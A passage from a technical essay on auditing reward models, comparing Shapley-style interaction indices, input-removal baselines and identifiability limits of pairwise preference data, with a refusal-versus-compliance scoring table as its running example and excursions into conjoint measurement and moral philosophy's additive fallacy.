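Σ_S μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ_(T⊆S) E_T]², with μ(S) ∝ (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

subject to an exact fit for the empty coalition and the full one. They prove that this is the only index of its regression type that keeps all four original axioms. It satisfies neither the recursive axiom nor the rule that Dhamdhere and colleagues put in its place.

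Dhamdhere and colleagues use x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ as a test case. Suppose a reward model gives a response 1 point each for being accurate, brief and polite, and 6 more if it is all three. Compared with a response that is none of these, the total is 9:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3 | – | – | 9 |
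| Grabisch-Roubens, up to pairs | 3 | 3 | – | 18 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 9 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | 0 | 3 | – | 9 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0 | 3 | – | 9 |

No pair of features has an interaction of its own in this model, but all four indices assign interactions to pairs because they have no three-way term for the bonus. Shapley-Taylor gives the most natural values for single features. n-Shapley and Faith-Shap give accuracy alone a value of zero, and would give it a negative value if the bonus were larger than 6. These two methods agree here only because there are three inputs. With four inputs and a four-way bonus of c, each pair gets c/3 from n-Shapley, 3c/10 from Faith-Shap and c/6 from Shapley-Taylor.

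Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair in the group lowers the total by 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the values used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing. It then has to divide the total of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, which gives each pair +0.1. The Grabisch-Roubens index gives each pair 0. An auditor could therefore describe working together as harmful, helpful or irrelevant, depending on the index.

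### The correspondence with additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg explain much of this disagreement by linking Shapley values to generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM of order 1 is a sum of curves, one per input. A GAM of order 2 adds terms for pairs of inputs, and higher orders add terms for larger groups. With d inputs, a GAM of order d can represent any function.

They prove that every rule for removing inputs corresponds to exactly one way of writing the model as such a sum, and vice versa, provided that a coalition's worth depends only on the inputs in it and the full coalition's worth equals the model's output. Choosing v is therefore equivalent to choosing a split, and the choice of baseline determines how mass is divided between b and c. As n grows from 1 to d, the n-Shapley values go from one number per input to the complete split. When n is less than d, the method folds interactions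 among more than n inputs into the values for smaller groups, so very different functions can have identical values.

A GAM of order n has no interactions above order n for an index to distribute among lower-order terms. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap values of order n all recover the terms of such a model exactly, as long as the auditor removes inputs by averaging over them independently of the inputs that remain. For a reward model without interactions, ordinary Shapley values therefore recover the offset and the main effect. They also tested this on a GAM fitted to travel data, and the values from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

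### Baselines and missing text

Enouen and Liu list three common ways to remove an input. The auditor can replace it with a fixed baseline value, average the score over the input's overall distribution (marginal removal), or average the score over the input's distribution given the values of the remaining inputs (conditional removal). Every row below is for the same score, +3 for refusing the harmful prompt. The marginal rows give refusing and complying equal weight. The last row uses the earlier dataset, in which the two sensible combinations make up 40% each and the other two 10% each.

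| How the auditor removes inputs | Prompt | Response | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: benign, comply | −1 | 0 | 12 |
| Baseline: benign, refuse | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline: harmful, comply | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Marginal, 50% harmful prompts | +1 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Marginal, 10% harmful prompts | +1.8 | +0.3 | 5.4 |
| Conditional | +0.25 | +0.45 | 1.5 |

Refusing gets its full 6 points only under the third baseline, which keeps the prompt fixed. The Shapley value is then the reward gap, which an auditor can find by running the reward model twice.

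Conditional removal avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can assign a nonzero value to an input that the model ignores. In the reward model without interactions, refusing never changes the score, but conditional removal gives it a value of −0.15 on the same dataset. Hoeffding's formula produced a spurious penalty there for the same reason. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives ignored inputs a value of zero under marginal removal but not under conditional removal.

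With text, the auditor also has to decide what replaces a missing piece. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the numerical representation of a missing word with zeros, and later methods used a mask token. Either approach can work for single words. But removing the whole response leaves the reward model nothing to score, so the auditor has to substitute another response, and the choice of substitute matters as much as it does in the table.

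### Computing cost and long texts

Computing exact Shapley values for d players requires the value of every coalition, which takes 2^d model runs per baseline. With the prompt and the response as the only players, that is four runs. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of the add-on components of AI agents, grouped its inputs into five components and evaluated all 32 coalitions. Treating each of twenty words as a player would take about a million runs, and Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 inputs.

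SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, handles about 1,000 words. It relies on the observation that only a few interactions in a language model's output are large. The algorithm masks words in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, records the outputs, and decodes which groups of words produced the changes. The result is a Fourier expansion, which is the functional ANOVA of the masking game when each word is kept with probability 1/2. An auditor can convert it into any of the indices above. Kang and colleagues give the example of the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods without interactions credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, whereas SPEX finds the double negative. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs for masked texts up to 20% more accurately than those methods.

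SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of words interacts strongly, the smaller groups within it usually do too, such as the pairs among three words. In two tasks, removing one member from a group on the list of largest interactions left a group that was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn this structure easily, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked texts and computes the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n runs for a text of n words, or 4,096 to 16,384 runs for 256 words. Averaged over their datasets, ProxySPEX's reconstructions of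 the model's outputs were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model without interactions.

Both methods would suit a reward model, whose output is a single number. An auditor could mask words in the prompt and the response together and look for large interactions that span the two. But their experiments concern sentiment, question answering and images, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to preference scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also questions how well SPEX's interactions match human reasoning. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer a question, but those annotations don't record which sentences work in combination.

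Units larger than single tokens are often the better choice. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) tracks interactions during the training of language models. It also finds that most are close to zero, and it notes that the units need not be single tokens. Even with few inputs, high-order interactions are hard to measure when v is an average over samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, which consist of one pure interaction. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one would have needed prohibitively many samples. With too few samples, spurious lower-order effects appeared.

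### Impossibility results

The three reward models in the refusal game had the same Shapley values but opposite or absent preferences about refusal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that its values add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline, and linear, meaning that an additive model's attributions treat each input separately. SHAP is one such method, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline.

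The task is to look at the attribution of one feature for one example and decide between two hypotheses about what happens when that feature changes a little, such as whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by sensitivity and specificity, the worst-case rates of correct decisions under each hypothesis, and prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality. For any local behaviour and any number, the proof constructs a model that behaves that way near the example and has that number as its attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's outputs near the baseline, far from the example, where the function can be chosen to produce the required total. The model class must be rich enough to contain such functions, and neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem is for continuous inputs, though Bilodeau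 and colleagues say the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than random guessing.

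Other critics reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discusses cases where features irrelevant to a prediction get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank them differently.

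Enouen and Liu reply that interactions cause the failure. They prove that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions, and that Faith-Shap of order k succeeds if and only if it has no interactions among more than k inputs. They suggest training a GAM on the same task and trusting SHAP if the GAM matches the original model. On a bird-classification task, the gap between the two models was large, and they expect the same for language.

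This seems to contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who also prove that attributions can have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for functions of a single variable, where no interaction is possible. Both results can hold because they assume the auditor has different information. One Shapley value gives the height of a curve relative to its average but not its slope. An auditor who has the values at every input can trace the whole curve, which describes the model if there are no interactions. The proposed check also has a weakness. Enouen and Liu show that when inputs are correlated, some GAMs have interactions under conditional removal. Given Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem, marginal removal seems the better choice for the check.

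*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead gives credit to groups of features. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. For refusal, the natural groups are combinations such as "refusing a harmful request", which is the interaction between refusing and the request being harmful.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing refusal directly takes only two evaluations per prompt, one for a refusal and one for an answer, and the difference between their scores is the reward gap for that prompt.

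## What preference comparisons can and cannot determine

The human choices used to train a reward model provide much less information than an auditor can get by running the model. They record only which of two responses a person preferred, often with one vote per pair. How much of the four-term split these choices determine depends on which responses people saw under which prompts.

### Why the prompt offset cancels

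Substituting the four terms into the reward gap gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

= [m + a(x) + b(y₁) + c(x,y₁)] − [m + a(x) + b(y₂) + c(x,y₂)]

= [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)]

The Bradley-Terry probability is the logistic function of this last line, which contains neither m nor a(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states as a proposition that two rewards produce exactly the same preference probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons therefore place no constraint on a(x), however many are collected.

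Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry model identifies the reward only up to a separate additive constant for each prompt. *Poolwise* accurately calls this a prompt-dependent offset. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write that the model identifies the reward up to an additive constant, which is true only within a single prompt.

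*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) illustrates the general rule with a shopping example. If people compare cars only with cars and phones only with phones, all the car scores can shift by the same amount without changing the probability of any choice. In preference data, the responses to each prompt form at least one such separate group, and sometimes several. If annotators compare A with B and C with D on the same prompt, and no other comparisons link the two pairs, the gap between the scores of A and C is unknown.

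Ratings determine the offset. *Poolwise* shows that when a model is trained on ratings by least squares, its average squared error on the responses to one prompt has two parts. One comes from errors in the score differences between responses, and the other is the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating. Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model scores them 1 and −1. The difference between the scores is correct, so the first part is 0, but the second is 3² = 9. Training on the ratings will raise both scores by 3, whereas Bradley-Terry training would leave them unchanged.

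Fang and colleagues study a model in which each response has a mean reward and a spread, which represents disagreement between annotators. Comparisons cannot determine the zero of the reward scale, nor can they determine its unit, because doubling every mean and every spread changes no preference probability. Fang and colleagues prove that even two yes-or-no labels per response determine both, if each label records whether the response clears a fixed threshold. With thresholds at 0 and 2, a response that clears the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time must have a mean of 2 and a spread of 2.

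The prompt offset that ratings determine depends on how the raters used the scale. In HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that annotators rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, about 26% of the variation in ratings lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, the share is near zero. If raters grade each answer against what the question allows, they will give similar average ratings to easy and hard prompts, and a model trained on those ratings will learn offsets close to zero.

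### When comparisons separate b from c

The reward gap is the sum of a difference in b and a difference in c, and comparisons on one prompt determine only that sum. If people compare refusing with complying only on the harmful prompt, and prefer refusing 99.8% of the time, the gap is about 6. It could be all main effect, all interaction, or 100 points of one and −94 of the other.

Judging the same two responses under a second prompt settles the matter. Subtracting one gap from the other removes b:

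[r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₁,y₂)] − [r(x₂,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂)] = c(x₁,y₁) − c(x₁,y₂) − c(x₂,y₁) + c(x₂,y₂)

In the refusal table, the difference between the two gaps is 6 − (−6) = 12. It would be 0 if the score were additive. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by the reference distribution over prompts, gives the difference in b. In general, n prompts crossed with k responses yield n(k − 1) independent gaps. Of these, k − 1 go to the main effects of the responses and the other (n − 1)(k − 1) to the interaction, so the gaps determine everything except the offsets.

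An ordinary preference dataset, by contrast, might have 1,000 prompts with two responses each, all of them distinct texts. That gives 1,000 gaps and 2,000 responses, so the main effects alone have 1,999 free numbers, far more than they need to reproduce every gap without an interaction. As with natural pairs in the functional ANOVA, b can absorb all of the context, so a scorer without access to the prompt can fit every label and every underlying probability. Mao and colleagues noticed this problem, and collecting more votes on each pair does not fix it.

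Comparisons can reveal an interaction even when no pair of responses is repeated across prompts. Suppose people compare A with B under one prompt, B with C under a second, and A with C under a third. If the reward is additive, the difference in reward between A and C must equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. If it doesn't, there is an interaction somewhere, but we can't tell from these three differences which prompt it occurs under. To measure the interaction for A and B, we need data that connect them under each of two prompts, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons on the same prompt.

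Comparing the same two responses under two prompts also takes more than one vote per prompt to show whether the preference changed. If 73% of people prefer A to B under both prompts, two votes, one from each prompt, will disagree 39% of the time, so a flipped label is weak evidence that the preference itself flipped.

Text poses a harder problem. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" makes sense under both prompts in the refusal table, but complying means giving a bomb recipe on the harmful prompt and advice about a video game on the benign one. Putting both texts in one column is a decision to count them as the same response. Real analyses make the same decision whenever they describe responses by features. Thousands of prompts may then have a refusal compared with an answer, but this gives plenty of overlap only if we assume that the refusals are interchangeable with one another, and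 likewise the answers.

Neural networks implicitly make an assumption of this kind. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory of the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a separate strength for each player in a tournament, doesn't apply directly to reward models, where one network scores all prompt-response pairs. What the network learns from one pair carries over to others that it represents similarly. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, still uses the classical results as a guide, treating comparisons as meaningful between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

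### What training recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start with the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ on prompt x, without assuming that it comes from a score. They prove that Bradley-Terry training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the model's, averaged over comparisons in proportion to how often each occurs in the data. Comparisons that never occur have zero weight, so the guarantee that training recovers the true probabilities covers only the pairs people compared. The guarantee also requires that some score in the model's class can reproduce those probabilities.

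Often no set of scores can match every pairwise preference. The Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Suppose people prefer A to C only 73% of the time. Training on just the first two comparisons puts A's reward 2 points above C's, while training on all three in equal numbers puts it 1.37 points above. The gap depends on which pairs people were shown, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

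The same theorem describes what happens when an auditor fits a reward without interactions to preferences that have them. If annotators' preferences follow the refusal table and 90% of the comparisons are on benign prompts, they prefer the refusal in about 10% of all comparisons. A scorer that ignores the prompt then converges on a reward gap between refusing and complying of −2.2, the log-odds of that share. The main effect of refusing relative to complying, averaged over the same prompts with the same weights, is −4.8. The two numbers differ because the first averages probabilities and the second averages reward gaps, and the logistic curve is not a straight line. An additive model fitted to choices therefore doesn't in general estimate the main effect that the functional ANOVA defines.

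### Human preferences and the trained model

None of these limits applies to a trained reward model, because the auditor can run it on pairs that no person ever compared. But the resulting split into main effects and interactions describes the network, and applying it to people's preferences requires a further inference.

Suppose two reward models are trained on the same 1,000 comparisons and both match every human label. One ignores prompts, while the other reproduces the refusal table on crossed pairs. An audit will correctly find no interaction in the first and a large one in the second. The human data can't determine which is closer to what people want, because the models disagree only on pairs that nobody labeled. Their difference comes from the starting network, the order of training and what the architecture can easily represent.

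The prompt offset is the extreme case, because the training loss does not depend on its value. Every trained model still has one, and an auditor can measure it to several decimal places. *Poolwise* found, however, that removing estimated offsets made reward models worse at picking good responses from a pool of many prompts, so the networks had learned something about prompts from a source other than the Bradley-Terry loss.

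The network's interactions are the ones that matter to a developer who is about to train a language model on the scores, regardless of where they came from. But they offer at best a hypothesis about whether annotators dislike refusals as such, and testing it requires new comparisons with the overlap that the old ones lacked.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Auditors often report win rates in place of scores, and a reward with no interaction can show one in win rates. Suppose that citing a source adds 2 points to an answer on every prompt. On one prompt the answer starts level with its rival, and on another it starts 3 points ahead:

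| | Gap before | Gap after | Win probability before | Win probability after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with rival | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Ahead of rival | 3 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Judged by win rates, the citation matters about nine times as much on the first prompt. Equal effects on win rates can also come from very unequal effects on the reward. Raising an answer's win rate by 4 percentage points requires 0.16 more points of reward if it starts at 50%, but 1.65 more if it starts at 95%.

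Psychologists encountered this problem in memory experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls further in the second condition. This doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because the theory is about the quality of the stored information, which the experimenter can't observe. Loftus draws four rising curves that convert quality into the probability of a correct answer, and all four fit the data. Under two of them, quality declines faster in the second condition. Under another it declines equally fast in both, and under the last it declines more slowly in the second.

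An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. Whether that transformation is plausible depends on what one knows about the measurement. Loftus points out that an analyst who knows the exact curve relating the underlying quantity to probability can avoid the problem by converting each probability back and analysing the quantity directly. Knowing only the curve's general shape helps less. If the curve flattens towards the top, interactions are ambiguous when the lines converge at high probabilities, as they do in the citation example. An S-shaped curve flattens at both ends, and Loftus concludes that knowing the curve has this shape helps no more than knowing only that it rises.

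The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices follow a logistic curve. Under that assumption, taking log-odds in the citation example gives a gain of 2 on both prompts. But Fang and colleagues point out that the model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between responses. Suppose one response is better than another by 2 points on average on each of two prompts, and that the spread in annotators' opinions of each response is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Under the paper's Gaussian model, people choose the better response 92% of the time on the first prompt and 68% on the second. A Bradley-Terry model converts these figures into gaps of 2.5 and 0.8. It would therefore have an interaction between prompt and response that reflects how much people disagree, even though the average preference is the same on both prompts.

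*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the problem to cases where the measurement is perfect. It gives a hypothetical example of runners who register for a race early or late and train alone or with a friend. Registering early adds two training runs a week and having a friend adds one, and these two effects do not interact. The four groups run 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a week and finish in 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes. A friend saves 5 minutes for those who registered late but only 1 minute for those who registered early, because extra training has diminishing returns. A reward model may work in a similar way, adding up features in one layer and applying a nonlinear function to the total in a later one.

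### Reversals of order

Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the reward. Suppose an increasing function g could turn a reward into a sum, so that g(r(x,y)) = A(x) + B(y). If y₁ scores higher than y₂ under one prompt, then B(y₁) exceeds B(y₂), so y₁ must score higher under every prompt. A reward that reverses the order of two responses between prompts is therefore not additive on any scale, which is why no rescaling makes the refusal table additive.

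Loftus counts a reversal in either factor, as do Garcia-Marques and colleagues. With two prompts and two responses, we can plot the data with a line for each prompt or a line for each response, and the interaction cannot be explained away if the lines cross in either plot. Garcia-Marques and colleagues conclude from this that, of the three effects in a two-by-two table (two main effects and one interaction), the smallest can always be explained away. In the refusal table, the interaction is the largest of the three.

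When people compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't show how one prompt's scores compare with another's. Suppose refusing scores 3 and complying scores 1 on one prompt, while they score 2 and 1.5 on another. Refusing wins on both prompts, but the order of the prompts reverses, since the first has the higher score for refusing and the lower score for complying. Ratings on a common scale could reveal that reversal. Comparisons show only gaps of 2 and 0.5 in the same direction, which a change of scale could make equal. Preference data can therefore establish an interaction without an assumption about scale only when people prefer y₁ to y₂ under one prompt and y₂ to y₁ under another.

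People's judgements contain interactions that no rescaling removes. Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate how likeable they found hypothetical people described by two adjectives. The ratings showed interactions between the adjectives, but the rating scale could have produced them. Birnbaum then asked for judgements of the difference in likeableness between two of these hypothetical people. The order of these judgements was inconsistent with additive models, which supported the view that the interactions were real.

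### When preferences can be written as a sum

Even without any reversal of order, it may be impossible to represent preferences as a sum of feature values. The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives the conditions under which such a sum exists. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the theory to the economist Gerard Debreu, in 1960, and to Duncan Luce and John Tukey, in 1964. The theory starts from an ordering of combinations, with no numbers attached, and addresses whether values can be assigned to the separate features so that their totals reproduce the ordering.

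Preferential independence rules out reversals by requiring that preferences among levels of some features don't depend on the levels at which the others are held. When at least three features matter and each varies continuously, preferential independence for every subset of the features guarantees that a sum of per-feature values can represent the preferences. These values are unique except for the choice of a common unit and a separate zero for each feature.

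With two features it is not enough, and the theory adds a condition called double cancellation. The following invented ranking shows why. One person ranks nine answers to the same question from worst (1) to best (9):

| | Curt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Partly accurate | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Accurate | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Greater accuracy is better at every tone, and a warmer tone is better at every level of accuracy. Now suppose that accuracy contributes A₁, A₂ or A₃ and tone contributes B₁, B₂ or B₃. The inaccurate neutral answer (rank 3) beats the partly accurate curt one (rank 2), and the partly accurate warm answer (rank 8) beats the accurate neutral one (rank 7):

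A₁ + B₂ > A₂ + B₁

A₂ + B₃ > A₃ + B₂

Adding these and cancelling A₂ and B₂, which appear on both sides, leaves

A₁ + B₃ > A₃ + B₁

If the scores were additive, the inaccurate warm answer would therefore beat the accurate curt one, but in the table it loses, rank 4 to rank 6. This argument uses only the ranks, so no increasing transformation of this person's scores can make them additive. An auditor looking for reversals would not have detected this, because the table contains none.

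The theorems in Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) and in later work assume that features vary finely enough for a change in one to exactly offset a change in another. Refusal has only two levels, so it doesn't meet this assumption. Gonzales studied the case where some features are discrete and gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. Every additive ordering must satisfy that condition, which is double cancellation with ties in place of preferences. In a finite table, even double cancellation doesn't guarantee that an ordering is additive, because longer cancellation conditions can still fail. A computer can check all the conditions at once by testing whether any set of effect sizes satisfies every inequality implied by the ranking. If one set does, many others usually do too, so the ranking alone leaves the sizes of the effects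 uncertain.

The example used two features of the response so that a person could compare any two of the nine answers. If the rows were prompts, the test would require someone to choose between a neutral answer to one question and a curt answer to another. Ordinary preference data doesn't include such comparisons, so double cancellation between prompt and response can be tested on ratings or a trained model's scores, but not on that data.

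### Generalized additive utility

When a full sum fails, a less demanding model may still hold. A generalized additive utility is a sum of terms for groups of features, and the groups may overlap. For accuracy, tone and length it might be

u(accuracy, tone, length) = u₁(accuracy, tone) + u₂(tone, length)

This model allows tone to interact with accuracy and with length, but it doesn't allow accuracy and length to interact with each other. At any fixed tone, shortening an answer therefore has the same effect whether or not the answer is accurate. This restriction makes the model informative, because a term that depended on all three features together could represent anything, as c(x,y) can in the four-term split.

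The separate terms are not unique, because tone occurs in both. For every warm answer, adding 5 to u₁ and subtracting 5 from u₂ leaves the total unchanged, but someone who read u₁ alone would see warmth become 5 points more valuable. Any function of tone can move between the terms in this way, just as mass moves between b and c. If tone appeared in a third term, the function could move there too.

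Some quantities don't depend on where the tone effect goes. The extra benefit of warmth in an accurate answer compared with an inaccurate one is

u₁(accurate, warm) − u₁(accurate, curt) − u₁(inaccurate, warm) + u₁(inaccurate, curt)

Moving a function of tone adds the same amount to the first and third terms and the same amount to the second and fourth, so the change cancels. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine this contrast, given a link function such as the logistic. The auditor needs a convention, such as a baseline answer or the averages used in functional ANOVA, to assign a value to warmth itself.

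### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have argued about whether a morally relevant factor must make the same difference in every case. The dispute grew out of two cases that James Rachels published in 1975. In one, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

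Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to generalizing from one pair of cases to all of them. As the encyclopedia entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains the argument, this inference is valid only if a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair where it alone varies. This assumes that the status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from its factors. Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined by some other function. If they multiply, a factor that matters greatly can make no difference when another is zero. Kagan also observes that someone could produce an equally good pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. Rachels's method of arguing from one pair would then prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't. An auditor who edits one feature under one prompt and draws a conclusion about its value in general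 makes the same inference.

Several replies dispute the cases without challenging the assumption. Frances Kamm suggests that Smith and Jones are not equivalent, because it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Scott Hill adds a third man, who finds the cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die. Hill judges this worse than what either Smith or Jones did, and concludes in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that at least one of the conflicting intuitions must be mistaken. That follows if each intuition is a verdict on killing in general, but if killing interacts with the circumstances, both can be right about their own cases.

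A more radical reply is that additivity rules out very little. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. This is a reversal of order, like the one in the refusal table, so no sum of a value for virtue and a value for happiness can express it. Brown shows that other parts will do. Let the four combinations have these values:

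| Combination | Value | Value of the part "not this combination" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

A virtuous and happy person has three of the parts in the last column: not both virtuous and unhappy, not both vicious and unhappy, and not both vicious and happy. Their values add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, as required, and the other rows work the same way. Brown proves that such values always exist, whatever the combinations are worth. On this account, additivity is a substantive claim only when the parts can exist on their own. A quarter of a painting can, but "being red" can't exist without some particular shade. A main effect of refusal seems closer to "being red", since a reward model only scores a refusal under some prompt.

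Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, considers reasons for action instead of values. In one example, two villains may each flip a switch, and a bomb explodes if exactly one switch is flipped. There is reason to panic if one villain reaches a switch, but not if both or neither do. No pair of weights for the two villains gives the right answer in all four cases, even with an adjustable threshold. Keeling allows that defenders of additivity can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and that the villains matter only because they affect whether it does. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, likewise begins a defence of additivity by asking which things ultimately bear value.

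*A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker, 2022) keeps the idea of weighing reasons on a scale but lets context set each reason's weight before the weights are compared. This works for a single decision, and the reward gap on a single prompt fits it. But it gives up the claim that a reason has the same weight in every context, and additive audits make that claim.

An auditor can follow the additivists and redescribe the features so that the scores become additive. In the refusal table, the new features would be "refuses a harmful request" and "answers a harmless one", each with a positive value. But the auditor has to know which combinations matter before choosing the features, and usually has to measure the interaction to find out. The summary also gets longer, because each combination that matters needs its own number.

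## The dispute over reading main effects when interactions are present

One way to deal with an interaction is to redefine the features until their effects on the score are additive. More commonly, people leave the features as they are and report their main effects anyway. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s about whether a factor's main effect means anything when that factor interacts with another. Economists and political scientists later had much the same argument about field experiments and surveys.

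### The principle of marginality

The best-known objection comes from *A Reformulation of Linear Models* (Nelder, 1977). Nelder treats the interaction between two factors, before any constraints, as a table with one free number for each combination of levels. The table already contains its row and column totals, so it includes everything the main effects could express. Nelder calls the main effects marginal to the interaction. This relation doesn't depend on the data collected, whereas a correlation between inputs does.

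To test whether a term is needed, statisticians fit a model with and without it, and call the reduction in squared error the term's sum of squares. If the model already has a free parameter for every cell, adding a main effect doesn't reduce the error, so its sum of squares is zero. A widely used program of the time nevertheless printed positive sums of squares, because it constrained the interaction in a way that left some variation for the main effect to explain. This tests the hypothesis that a factor has effects in particular cases but that they average exactly zero. Nelder thought such models were "of no practical interest".

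The refusal table is such a model only because its scores are invented and its two prompts have equal weight. If 51% of the prompts were harmful, the average advantage of refusing over complying would be 0.12 instead of 0. But *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* describes a disagreement with the psychologists Heathcote and Matzke, who argue against ruling out in advance a model where an effect varies from person to person but averages exactly zero.

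Venables (2000), in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, objects that if the effect of changing A depends on B, anyone who wants to predict that effect has to know B, and it is hard to see what use the main effect is. The paper also uses timber data to show how much a lower-order term can depend on an arbitrary zero point. In a regression of hardness on density and its square, the linear coefficient is 9.43 with a standard error of 14.94, so the linear term looks dispensable. When density is measured from its median instead, the coefficient is 51.99 with a standard error of 2.63. Both equations describe the same curve, but the first coefficient is the slope at a density of zero, which no timber has.

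Regressions with interactions have the same problem. If an auditor codes benign prompts as 0 and harmful prompts as 1, the coefficient on refusing is −6, which is the effect of refusing on benign prompts. Swapping the codes makes it +6, the effect on harmful prompts. Centring the code on the share p of harmful prompts gives 12p − 6, the average effect for that share. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (2025) warns readers not to interpret such coefficients as main effects, even after centring.

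### Type II and Type III sums of squares

When every cell has the same number of observations, the usual methods agree on the main effects. With unequal counts they can disagree badly. Suppose an auditor scores 24 responses, and the average in each cell matches the refusal table:

| | Refuse | Comply | Refusing minus complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | +3 (12 responses) | −3 (4 responses) | +6 |
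| Benign prompts | −2 (2 responses) | +4 (6 responses) | −6 |

A Type II analysis compares a model that has only prompt effects with an additive model that has prompt and response effects. The additive model averages the two differences in the last column, giving each row a weight equal to the product of its two counts divided by their sum. The weights are 12 × 4/16 = 3 and 2 × 6/8 = 1.5, so the main effect of refusing relative to complying is

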